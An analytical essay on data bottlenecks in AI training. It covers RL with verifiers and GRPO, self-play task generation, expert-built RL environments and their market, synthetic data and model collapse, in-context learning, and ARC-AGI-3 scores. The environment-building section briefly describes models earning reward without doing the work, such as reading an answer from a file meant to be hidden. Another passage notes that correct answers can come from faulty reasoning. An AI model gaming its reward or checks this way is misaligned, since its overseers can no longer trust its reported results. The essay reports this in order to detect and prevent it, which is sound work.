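A bigger limitation is that a learned simulator's accuracy depends on the real experience it was trained on. Small errors add up as it predicts further ahead. Ye and colleagues give the example of the tennis game Pong, where it's easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball but hard to predict exactly when. They had EfficientZero predict the total points over several steps instead of the points at each step. That helps with timing, but while a learned simulator can multiply a small amount of data, it can't do much about parts of the game that the data doesn't cover.

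### From games to language models

Reinforcement learning with a verifier applies the same idea to language models, with the verifier replacing the rules that decide who has won. It usually doesn't use a learned simulator, because the real checks are quick to run. Running a test suite, for example, is faster and more accurate than having a large network predict the results. This no longer holds when each attempt involves something slow, such as a large training run.

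A language model solving assigned problems also has no opponent that improves with it, so someone has to supply tasks of the right difficulty. Companies pay a lot for environments that contain such tasks.

The role of difficulty is easiest to see in the arithmetic of GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the verifier scores each one. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average:

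push on an attempt = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive push makes every token in an attempt more likely in future, and a negative push makes them all less likely. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two of its fixes pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful attempt gets a push of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

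| Passes out of 8 | Average score | Push on each pass | Push on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to push | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to push |

A single success among seven failures gets the strongest push, which is sensible because the model can learn the most from that attempt. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the computing it used. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the tasks it most needs to learn.

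This also happens with tasks the model can occasionally solve. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time (0.99 to the power 8), and 64 attempts all fail 53% of the time. At a success rate of one in 10,000, all 64 fail more than 99% of the time. More computing helps with tasks at the 1% level but soon becomes too expensive for those at one in 10,000.

One solution is to give partial credit. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created programming puzzles based on an old video game, using a new programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a small model failed all 128 of its attempts at each puzzle, and training with ordinary GRPO didn't help. The researchers then scored each program by the fraction of tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, still solving under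 1% of the puzzles completely. When they switched back to requiring every test to pass, the model improved little for about another 450 steps. Then it suddenly learned the method and went on to solve the whole family.

Cai and colleagues used a few demonstrations instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and had a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 of them. The model learned from those solutions before returning to RL. Averaged over five models, this raised the share of competition problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

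These results are encouraging where data is scarce, because 20 worked solutions take little effort to produce. But in both cases somebody already knew how to recognise partial progress or where to get a correct solution, and in new research, researchers may know neither.

### Models that set their own problems

If good tasks are scarce, a model could perhaps write its own. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the program to establish the correct answer, so no person has to provide one.

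Zhao and colleagues reward the model for setting puzzles that are hard but possible for it to solve. If it solves its own puzzle in one attempt out of eight, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 for setting it. If it solves the puzzle every time or never, it gets no reward. This keeps the difficulty matched to the model's ability, as playing an equally matched opponent does for AlphaZero.

The process began with a single program that returned its input. Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best similar model trained on human-made problems. The model's mathematics score rose by 15 points, although it trained only on programming tasks. The average gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.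 The smallest model seemed to level off on its training tasks, while the larger ones kept improving.

"Absolute zero" is a slight exaggeration, because the model was pretrained on an enormous amount of human-written code and mathematics. The starting model mattered a lot. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-made problems.

Other researchers soon built on the idea. R-Zero rates a problem by how much the solver's answers agree with each other, instead of using an outside check. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions with a search engine.

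Plateaus have been a common problem. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that in R-Zero, the setter stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. It suggests that this happens because a model that writes questions can keep earning its reward with small variations on one kind of question, whereas in games such as chess, an opponent's replies keep producing new positions.

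A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes work that finds collapse is the normal outcome unless the developer controls which problems enter the training data and ties the reward to something real. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains two remedies that bring back human material. R-Few guides the setter with a small pool of human-labelled examples, and SPICE bases its questions on existing documents. Both methods need some human data, though much less than writing every task by hand would.

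The most ambitious version replaces pretraining itself. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) train one model to generate sequences using arbitrary small computer programs, and another to predict them. They reward the generator for sequences that the predictor can only just learn. Neither model is trained on human data, yet the predictor gets steadily better at predicting several kinds of natural data as training compute increases. This is still a proof of concept, and a model trained this way could not discover facts about the world, such as what a particular drug does.

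### Does this kind of training add new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how much RL with a verifier teaches models. It compares models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

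Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had made those solutions less varied. If so, RL can't make up for skills missing from the pretraining data. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

More recent evidence supports part of this. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model with its RL-trained version on 120 competition problems. RL had raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the combined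 models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

So most of the original model's writing was already good enough. RL may still have taught it something, since a chess player who improves one move in 25 may win many more games. Zhang and colleagues also found that the borrowed tokens changed everything that came after them and made the answers nearly twice as long.

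The opposing evidence comes from tasks that the original model can't do. The clearest case is the puzzles designed by Sun and colleagues, on which a model went from no successes in 128 attempts to a complete solution. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model practised making target numbers out of smaller ones, but its training excluded every puzzle of a certain pattern. It still learned to use that pattern. The original model could write expressions with the pattern, but hardly ever for the right puzzle.

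Researchers disagree about when RL can combine skills like this. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it can, provided the model first learns the basic skills separately. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found that a model given only one-step examples almost never solved two-step programming tasks. Adding two-step demonstrations to the training helped far more than RL did.

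Researchers agree more about skills that a model lacks altogether. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising basic skills helps little with a task that also requires an unfamiliar skill. Sun and colleagues' models coped with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

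The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that RL can produce abilities a model didn't usefully have before, but only if it has something to build on, such as the component skills, a way to earn partial credit, or a few demonstrations. Yue and colleagues were right about ordinary pass-or-fail training on the models they tested, but the limit they found doesn't apply to RL in general. All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the results apply to frontier models, which are over a hundred times larger and are trained with RL for much longer.

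The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. The company can pick out the correct answer if it has a reliable verifier, but otherwise it can't tell which of the 256 answers to trust. Raising the success rate on the first attempt to 60% is then very useful, even if it counts only as bringing out an existing ability.

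### Mathematics, the strongest case

Mathematics has most of what AlphaZero needed. Its rules are exact, trying an argument takes only computation, and a proof is either valid or not. AI has also made its most impressive progress in mathematics.

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026 they began to prove minor open conjectures. That May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published ten more proofs in mathematics and computer science in August.

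In September the company announced that its system had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It is one of only seven such problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with one of OpenAI's researchers, Patel (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 40 a second. Patel estimates that a person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through as much.

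These results show how far a model can go beyond its human examples when it can make a huge number of attempts and tell good ones from bad. Nobody could have given the model an example of a proof that no person had found. But it did have centuries of mathematical writing to draw on, so the results don't show that AI can manage without human data.

But people had chosen the problems. The philosopher Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of the subject, and not the most interesting. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions to ask, and the best questions open up new fields, such as probability theory. The possible statements that would fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could settle each one in a microsecond would need some way to find the few that matter.

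Ord attributes the gap to a lack of data. There are no good benchmarks for asking mathematical questions, so there is also no good training data or automatic reward for it. He says there is very little evidence on whether AI can do it, and thinks AI might learn quickly. He wrote this in August, before the Navier–Stokes result. Patel replies that AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem without asking deep questions, and thinks AI research depends even less on that skill than mathematics does.

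Good ideas are hard to reward because recognising them can take a very long time. *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the maths educator, discusses whether there is a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that there isn't one. A few years later Évariste Galois approached the same question through the symmetries of the solutions and laid the foundations of group theory, which later became important in physics and cryptography. The academy rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow, and mathematicians took about a century to absorb the idea fully. A proof checker would give Abel's proof and a completed version of Galois's the same score.

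### What an automatic check misses

Even in mathematics, many verifiers check only the final answer, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest competition problems their models could solve. The RL-trained model had answered six of these problems correctly, but only four of them had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. On an easier set, 23 of 25 did, so checking the final answer was less reliable on the harder problems.

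Software tests are harder to pass by luck, but they also leave a lot out. METR found that open-source maintainers would reject many AI-written patches that pass a benchmark's automatic tests. A patch can pass the tests but be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. Maintainers care about all of this because other people will have to work with the code for years.

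More training against the same tests won't teach a model which passing patches a maintainer would accept. Suppose a model writes eight patches that all pass, but a maintainer would accept only four. Every patch scores 1. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which is also 1, so all eight patches get an advantage of zero and the model doesn't learn to favor the four good ones.

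## Can expert-made and synthetic data fill the gaps?

A maintainer who read all eight patches could pick out the four good ones. AI companies now pay large numbers of people for this kind of judgement. Some write demonstrations, and others write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain so that a second model can mark attempts. Specialists also help engineers build RL environments for work that has no ready-made tests, such as drafting a contract or filing an expense report.

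A rubric with many items makes partial credit possible. When the data company Surge AI trained a 122-billion-parameter model on office tasks, only 16.8% of the tasks produced any reward if an attempt had to meet every criterion, compared with 82.7% if the reward was the share of criteria met. Frontier models can still learn a lot from expert rubrics. According to *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the best model in June 2026 met every criterion on only 40.4% of a set of tasks with many requirements.

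### What the companies buy

One of the largest sellers is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting business. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, from a financial document obtained by The Information, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and that about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network contains more than five million experts.

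Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. Split evenly among five million people, that would be about $80 each, so most of them can't have done much work.

| What a developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Record of a user's actions in an app, in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) |
| Full recording of a workplace task, in China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |
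| One RL task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |

The Chinese prices come from industry insiders quoted in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), and the others come from Barber and Denain. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so a bad task usually wastes more money on computing than it cost to buy.

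Developers spend far more on computing than on outside data. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue from all its customers in half a year was about 6% of that. OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in one year and less in later years, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026.

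Companies spend more on data than these purchases, because they also use their own staff and chips to make it. Transformer mentions guesses that generating data takes about 20% of computing. If those guesses are right, companies spend more on making data than on buying it.

### Building an imitation law firm

In Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody explains how Mercor built a legal environment with lawyers from top firms. He divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks.

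The world is the situation in which the model works. For a company takeover, it might contain the client's contracts, several weeks of emails and a folder of notes, some of them out of date. The apps are working copies of the software a lawyer would use to read and edit those files. Even a fairly simple business can require a lot of material. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes Surge AI's simulated customer-support organisation, which contains more than 2,500 records, such as customers and orders, and 23 tools for working with them.

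The lawyers then write tasks, such as finding which of the client's 40 contracts the other party could cancel after the takeover. The rubric for this task could require the model to name the three correct contracts, cite the relevant clauses, and notice that a later amendment had removed the right to cancel from a fourth. A model that only searched for the usual wording would lose a point for the fourth contract.

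Next the builders have to check that the task works. A second expert can try to solve it without seeing the answer, to confirm that it can be solved. The builders also run models on the task to see whether any can earn the reward without doing the work, for example by finding the answer in a file that should have been hidden. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

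Software tasks allow a simpler check. Prime Intellect, which publishes open environments, confirms that a task's tests pass with a known repair and fail without it. It finds that a surprising fraction of open task data doesn't meet this standard. Huxiu notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of software repairs, after finding substantial problems in 82 of the 138 tasks it inspected.

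### Can the companies hire enough experts?

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. McIntyre finds it hard to hire people who are very good at such attacks. He warned that developers who try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed, saying experts aren't that hard to find but are hard to manage and check. One worry is that contractors may secretly have a model do the work. Huxiu also describes claims that some suppliers get experts to vouch for synthetic data. Buyers, now more careful, train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and stop buying from suppliers whose data is messy.

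Both views can be right, because there are many more corporate lawyers than outstanding attackers of AI systems. How much a shortage matters also depends on how many tasks a model needs. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-made examples nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Mercor (2026) later trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on 1,928 expert-made tasks, which raised its success rate from 16.11% to 27.29% on 480 tasks it hadn't trained on.

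Suppose a field has 200 top specialists who each spend five hours a week making tasks, and each task takes 20 hours to write and check. In a year of 50 working weeks they would make 2,500 tasks, more than the 1,928 Mercor used. With only 20 specialists, making 1,928 tasks would take almost eight years. A shortage of experts is therefore a serious obstacle mainly in small fields, unless the specialists work on tasks full-time or models help them. But even after Mercor's training, the model failed almost three-quarters of the tasks, so mastering the work may take many more examples.

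### Four ways to make synthetic data

Developers can avoid some of this work by having models produce the data. The cheapest way is to rewrite existing text, such as by turning an untidy web page into a clear explanation or questions and answers. Feiyang Kang and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) by training more than 1,000 models, with up to about 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than on web text, and training only on textbook-style material written from scratch did notably worse in many subjects.

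Rewriting helps a model learn more from a page but doesn't add facts the page left out, so it does little for coverage.

Developers can also generate new problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. The Self-play Theorem Prover, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma built in 2025, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on human-written mathematical statements and on new ones that the model generated. The proof checker Lean verified every proof. The model proved 28.5% of a standard collection of statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system that trained only on existing statements. The systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

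Training on a stronger model's outputs is the most dependable method when such a model exists. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* had that model attempt real software repairs, collected 67,074 trajectories, and trained smaller models on them. A student model with 235 billion parameters solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the teacher's 66.5%. Together AI used the same teacher to make 155,000 successful trajectories, and a student with 32 billion parameters, a fifteenth as many as the teacher, reached 59.4%. Any flaws in the benchmark affect both students' scores.

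Stronger models don't always produce better training data. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Etash Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on teaching small models to reason. Answers from QwQ-32B made better training data than answers from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on benchmarks. Their final 7-billion-parameter model learned to reason entirely from model-written answers. It scored 53% on a 2025 mathematics competition, 15.3 points more than the model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

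Finally, a model can build environments. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues had a system write 3,255 command-line tasks with automatic tests. RL on these tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same system, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people wrote. Much of what the model learned seems specific to the kind of task the system produced.

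### Model collapse

A well-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues started with a 125-million-parameter language model and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then continued passages from those articles until it had produced a data set of the same size. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on this synthetic text, had it write the next data set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

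The simplest version of the problem involves numbers rather than text. Take a bell curve with variance σ², which measures how spread out its values are. Draw M numbers from it, fit a new curve to them, and draw the next M numbers from the new curve. A small sample often misses rare values, so on average each curve is narrower than the one before:

average variance after n generations = σ² × (1 − 1/M)^n

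With 100 numbers in each sample, 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. Similarly, a language model trained repeatedly on its own output would tend to lose unusual facts and ways of writing first.

But Shumailov and colleagues had replaced all the real data with synthetic data. When they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training set, performance got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then studied what happens if developers keep all the earlier data and add each new synthetic batch to it. For a simple statistical model, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) derived the error after n generations, where e is the error after the first:

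If each batch replaces the last: n × e

If the batches accumulate: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After 100 generations, the error has grown 100-fold if each new batch of synthetic data replaces the old data, but at most 1.64-fold if each batch is added to it. When data is added, the growth never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645-fold, however long the process continues, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the whole collection. The researchers found the same pattern in small language models, which got worse when synthetic text replaced the old data but not when it was added.

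Developers also filter synthetic data, which neither experiment did. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human data and check what models write, but it probably won't stop progress by itself.

### Can a model teach itself work it can't do?

It is harder to answer the sceptics' objection, raised in the first section, that a model can't write good examples of work it can't yet do. Copying a better model's examples doesn't solve this for the best model in the world.

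However, a model can often create a useful task without being able to solve it. For example, it can delete a feature from a working program and keep the tests. Rebuilding the feature may take a hundred attempts, but the tests will show when one works. Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that setting a hard challenge and checking the answer are easier than solving it, so developers can use RL to produce better work than their human examples.

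Models don't always need worked examples to learn to reason. Microsoft AI (2026) used thousands of steps of reinforcement learning to train MAI-Thinking-1 to reason, without first showing it reasoning written by people or other models. Its base model had already learned from a great deal of human text, but the developers didn't have to supply examples of the particular way of thinking they wanted.

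A model can also write better examples if it spends longer on them. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Microsoft researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model try many ways to solve each mathematics problem, then trained it on the steps that most often led to the correct answer. After four rounds, it solved 78% of a standard set of problems on its first attempt, up from 59%. The experiment still needed outside help, as a much larger model wrote the first round of solutions and the training problems came with known answers.

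Extra thinking is less reliable when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 25 times and takes a majority vote. If each answer is correct 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the vote is correct 85% of the time, so it makes a better training example than a single answer. But if each answer is correct only 40% of the time, the vote is correct 15% of the time, and training on it would reinforce the mistake. Attempts by one model tend to share errors, so voting helps less than in this calculation.

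Neither method helps much with choosing a year's research direction. Checking the choice may take as long as the research, and a model with poor judgement can think for longer and still prefer the wrong project. Both also fail when the model lacks a fact that it can't work out. Foody points out that professional work depends partly on a particular company's systems, policies and standards. A model can't deduce an unwritten rule about which customers get a refund, so somebody has to record it or the model has to learn it on the job.

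### How far does practice on one task help with others?

Developers would need far fewer environments if practice at bookkeeping also made a model better at law. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a survey of AI-made environments, recommends separating a model's score on tasks like those it practised from its score on tasks that people made independently. Gandhi and colleagues' results show that the first score is easy to raise.

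Surge AI's results are more encouraging. RL, together with some imitation of demonstrations, raised its 122-billion-parameter model's score by 17.3 percentage points on new tasks similar to the training tasks. The model also gained 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three other tool-use benchmarks. The largest of these three gains was on Toolathlon, which Surge's environments had been named after, so that benchmark may not differ much from the training tasks. Training the Chinese model GLM 4.6 in the simulated customer-support organisation raised its success rate on new tasks there from 25.37% to 36.76%, with smaller gains on outside benchmarks.

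In another experiment, Surge AI trained a model on tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning, but no coding. The model still improved on software engineering benchmarks. It probably learned general habits that are useful in both settings, such as checking its work and continuing after an error. Absolute Zero, described in the last section, similarly improved at mathematics after training on programming puzzles.

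Surge sells these environments and has a reason to publish good results, so independent replications would be more convincing. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

Researchers still disagree about how well RL generalises. Davidson thinks that it generalises fairly weakly so far, and that automating AI research might require data for most parts of the job. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that RL already generalises in practice. Millidge doubts that models will only ever be good at what people put into their environments. Microsoft AI trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety, which suggests that it doesn't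 rely on training in one area to cover the others.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a government list that divides American occupations into 18,797 tasks, of which public benchmarks cover 924. Suppose RL didn't generalise at all between them, and each needed as many training tasks as Mercor used in its experiment:

18,797 × 1,928 ≈ 36 million training tasks

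At $200 to $2,000 each, 36 million training tasks would cost $7 billion to $72 billion, which companies that spend $10 billion a quarter on computing could afford over several years. If each task took an expert ten hours, the whole set would take 360 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 200,000 people. If a model that practiced one occupational task also learned nine others, about 20,000 people would be enough.

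This estimates only the scale, and it may be too high because Mercor's 1,928 tasks already covered three professions. It may also be too low, because those tasks didn't bring the model close to mastery and the list of occupations doesn't separate out all the skills that make a good researcher. Still, the estimate suggests that developers could fill many of the gaps for ordinary office work even if RL generalised badly. They would have more trouble with skills that few people have or that nobody can score.

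### What does fast catching-up show?

The results from Nebius and Together AI support part of Patel's argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that rivals catch up quickly by copying data. With a good teacher model and enough trajectories, a developer can reproduce much of its skill in a smaller model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models in this way, according to Transformer.

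Rivals can also buy data directly. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays an estimate from Forbes that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The estimate comes secondhand from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes environments from Surge played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Barber and Denain report that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared access, so sellers have good reason to sell the same one to several developers.

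User data can also help smaller companies. SemiAnalysis writes that user data lets Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models without a large lab's resources.

All of this is good evidence that data can spread skills between companies, but weaker evidence that data created those skills. A student model that learns from a leading model's answers benefits from everything that made those answers good, including the leading company's algorithms and the computing it used for RL. Rivals could therefore benefit from a better algorithm through the data it helped produce, even if they never learned how the algorithm worked. Patel's evidence would look much the same whether the original advance came from data, algorithms or computing.

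Catching up is also cheaper than going first for reasons unrelated to data. Followers know which results are possible, can avoid some failed experiments and can use cheaper chips. A better test would compare companies that have similar computing power and know the same techniques but differ in their access to expert data and to stronger models' outputs. Until someone can make that comparison, the four-month lag of open models is better evidence of how quickly skills spread than of how quickly the leading company can acquire new ones.

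## Can in-context learning make up for missing training data?

Expert-made data, synthetic data and RL are all used to change a model's weights, whereas in-context learning relies on what is in the model's input. If in-context learning worked well enough, a company could paste its refund policy into the input instead of teaching the model the policy with a set of training examples.

### How a model learns from its input

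Suppose a user gives a model a 30-page manual for a programming language invented last week, in which lists are numbered from 1. The user asks for a program that prints the first five prices in a list. Most programs in the model's training data number lists from 0, so the model starts at 0, and the compiler returns an error. The input now contains the manual, the faulty program and the error message. The model corrects the line, and if the user asks for a second program, it will probably start at 1.

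The model does this with a mechanism called attention. For each new token, it scores every earlier token in the input for relevance and draws more information from those with higher scores. When it is about to write a list position, the error message and the manual's sentence about numbering score highly, which makes "1" more likely. The weights only have to supply the general skill of finding and applying information from earlier text. Pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at this, because any document that defines a term and uses it later requires that skill.

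The model would learn much more slowly by training on the manual. Each update moves the weights only slightly, because a large change would disturb everything else they store. A new fact usually has to appear many times, preferably in different wordings, before a model can use it reliably.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold about 1.1 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model processes an input, it keeps about 2.6 million bits of intermediate results for each token, about 35 million times as much. Much of that is redundant, so the ratio exaggerates how much more the model learns from an input token than from a training token. But it helps explain why a model can quote a manual in its input and reproduce only roughly one from its training.

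### Grammars, manuals and invented laws

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues made a translation test from a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The next year, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given these materials in a single input, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them, though it did worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar.

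Putting more examples in a model's input often helps. When Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of solved examples instead of the usual handful, its performance kept improving on many tasks, and on some it did about as well as a model trained on the examples.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using material that experts wrote so that no model could have learned it in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an imaginary product. Each of the 500 sets of documents took about 20 hours to prepare, including its questions and marking criteria. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%.

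In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the manual for a drone delivery service. A user wanted to send hazardous goods in gusty wind and told it to use a command that wasn't in the manual to skip the safety checks. Gemini correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace clearance, the drone's number and the destination, so it met only two of the four criteria.

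The scoring is strict because an answer must meet every criterion, and tasks average 16.6 criteria each. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about 25% of tasks. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true rate per criterion is probably lower than 92%, but the models learned more from the documents than the headline score suggests.

The models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or explore a simulation, averaging about 12% on those tasks. This result is more worrying for research, because a phenomenon that nobody has explained yet has no manual for a model to learn from. However, all ten models date from 2025, and the main results include no human baseline.

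### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests newer models on this kind of discovery. It consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games. The player knows which actions are available but has to find out what they do and what the goal is.

For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. Each game was beaten by at least two people. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

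A typical person wouldn't score 100%. In the 25 games with published results, people beat the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who got stuck.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. A blog post from the spring, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

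Part of the jump came from letting models keep more of their own reasoning. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the developer's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and shortens the record when it gets too long. This shortening is called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two:

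| Reasoning effort | Score with the model's own notes | Score with reasoning kept and compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

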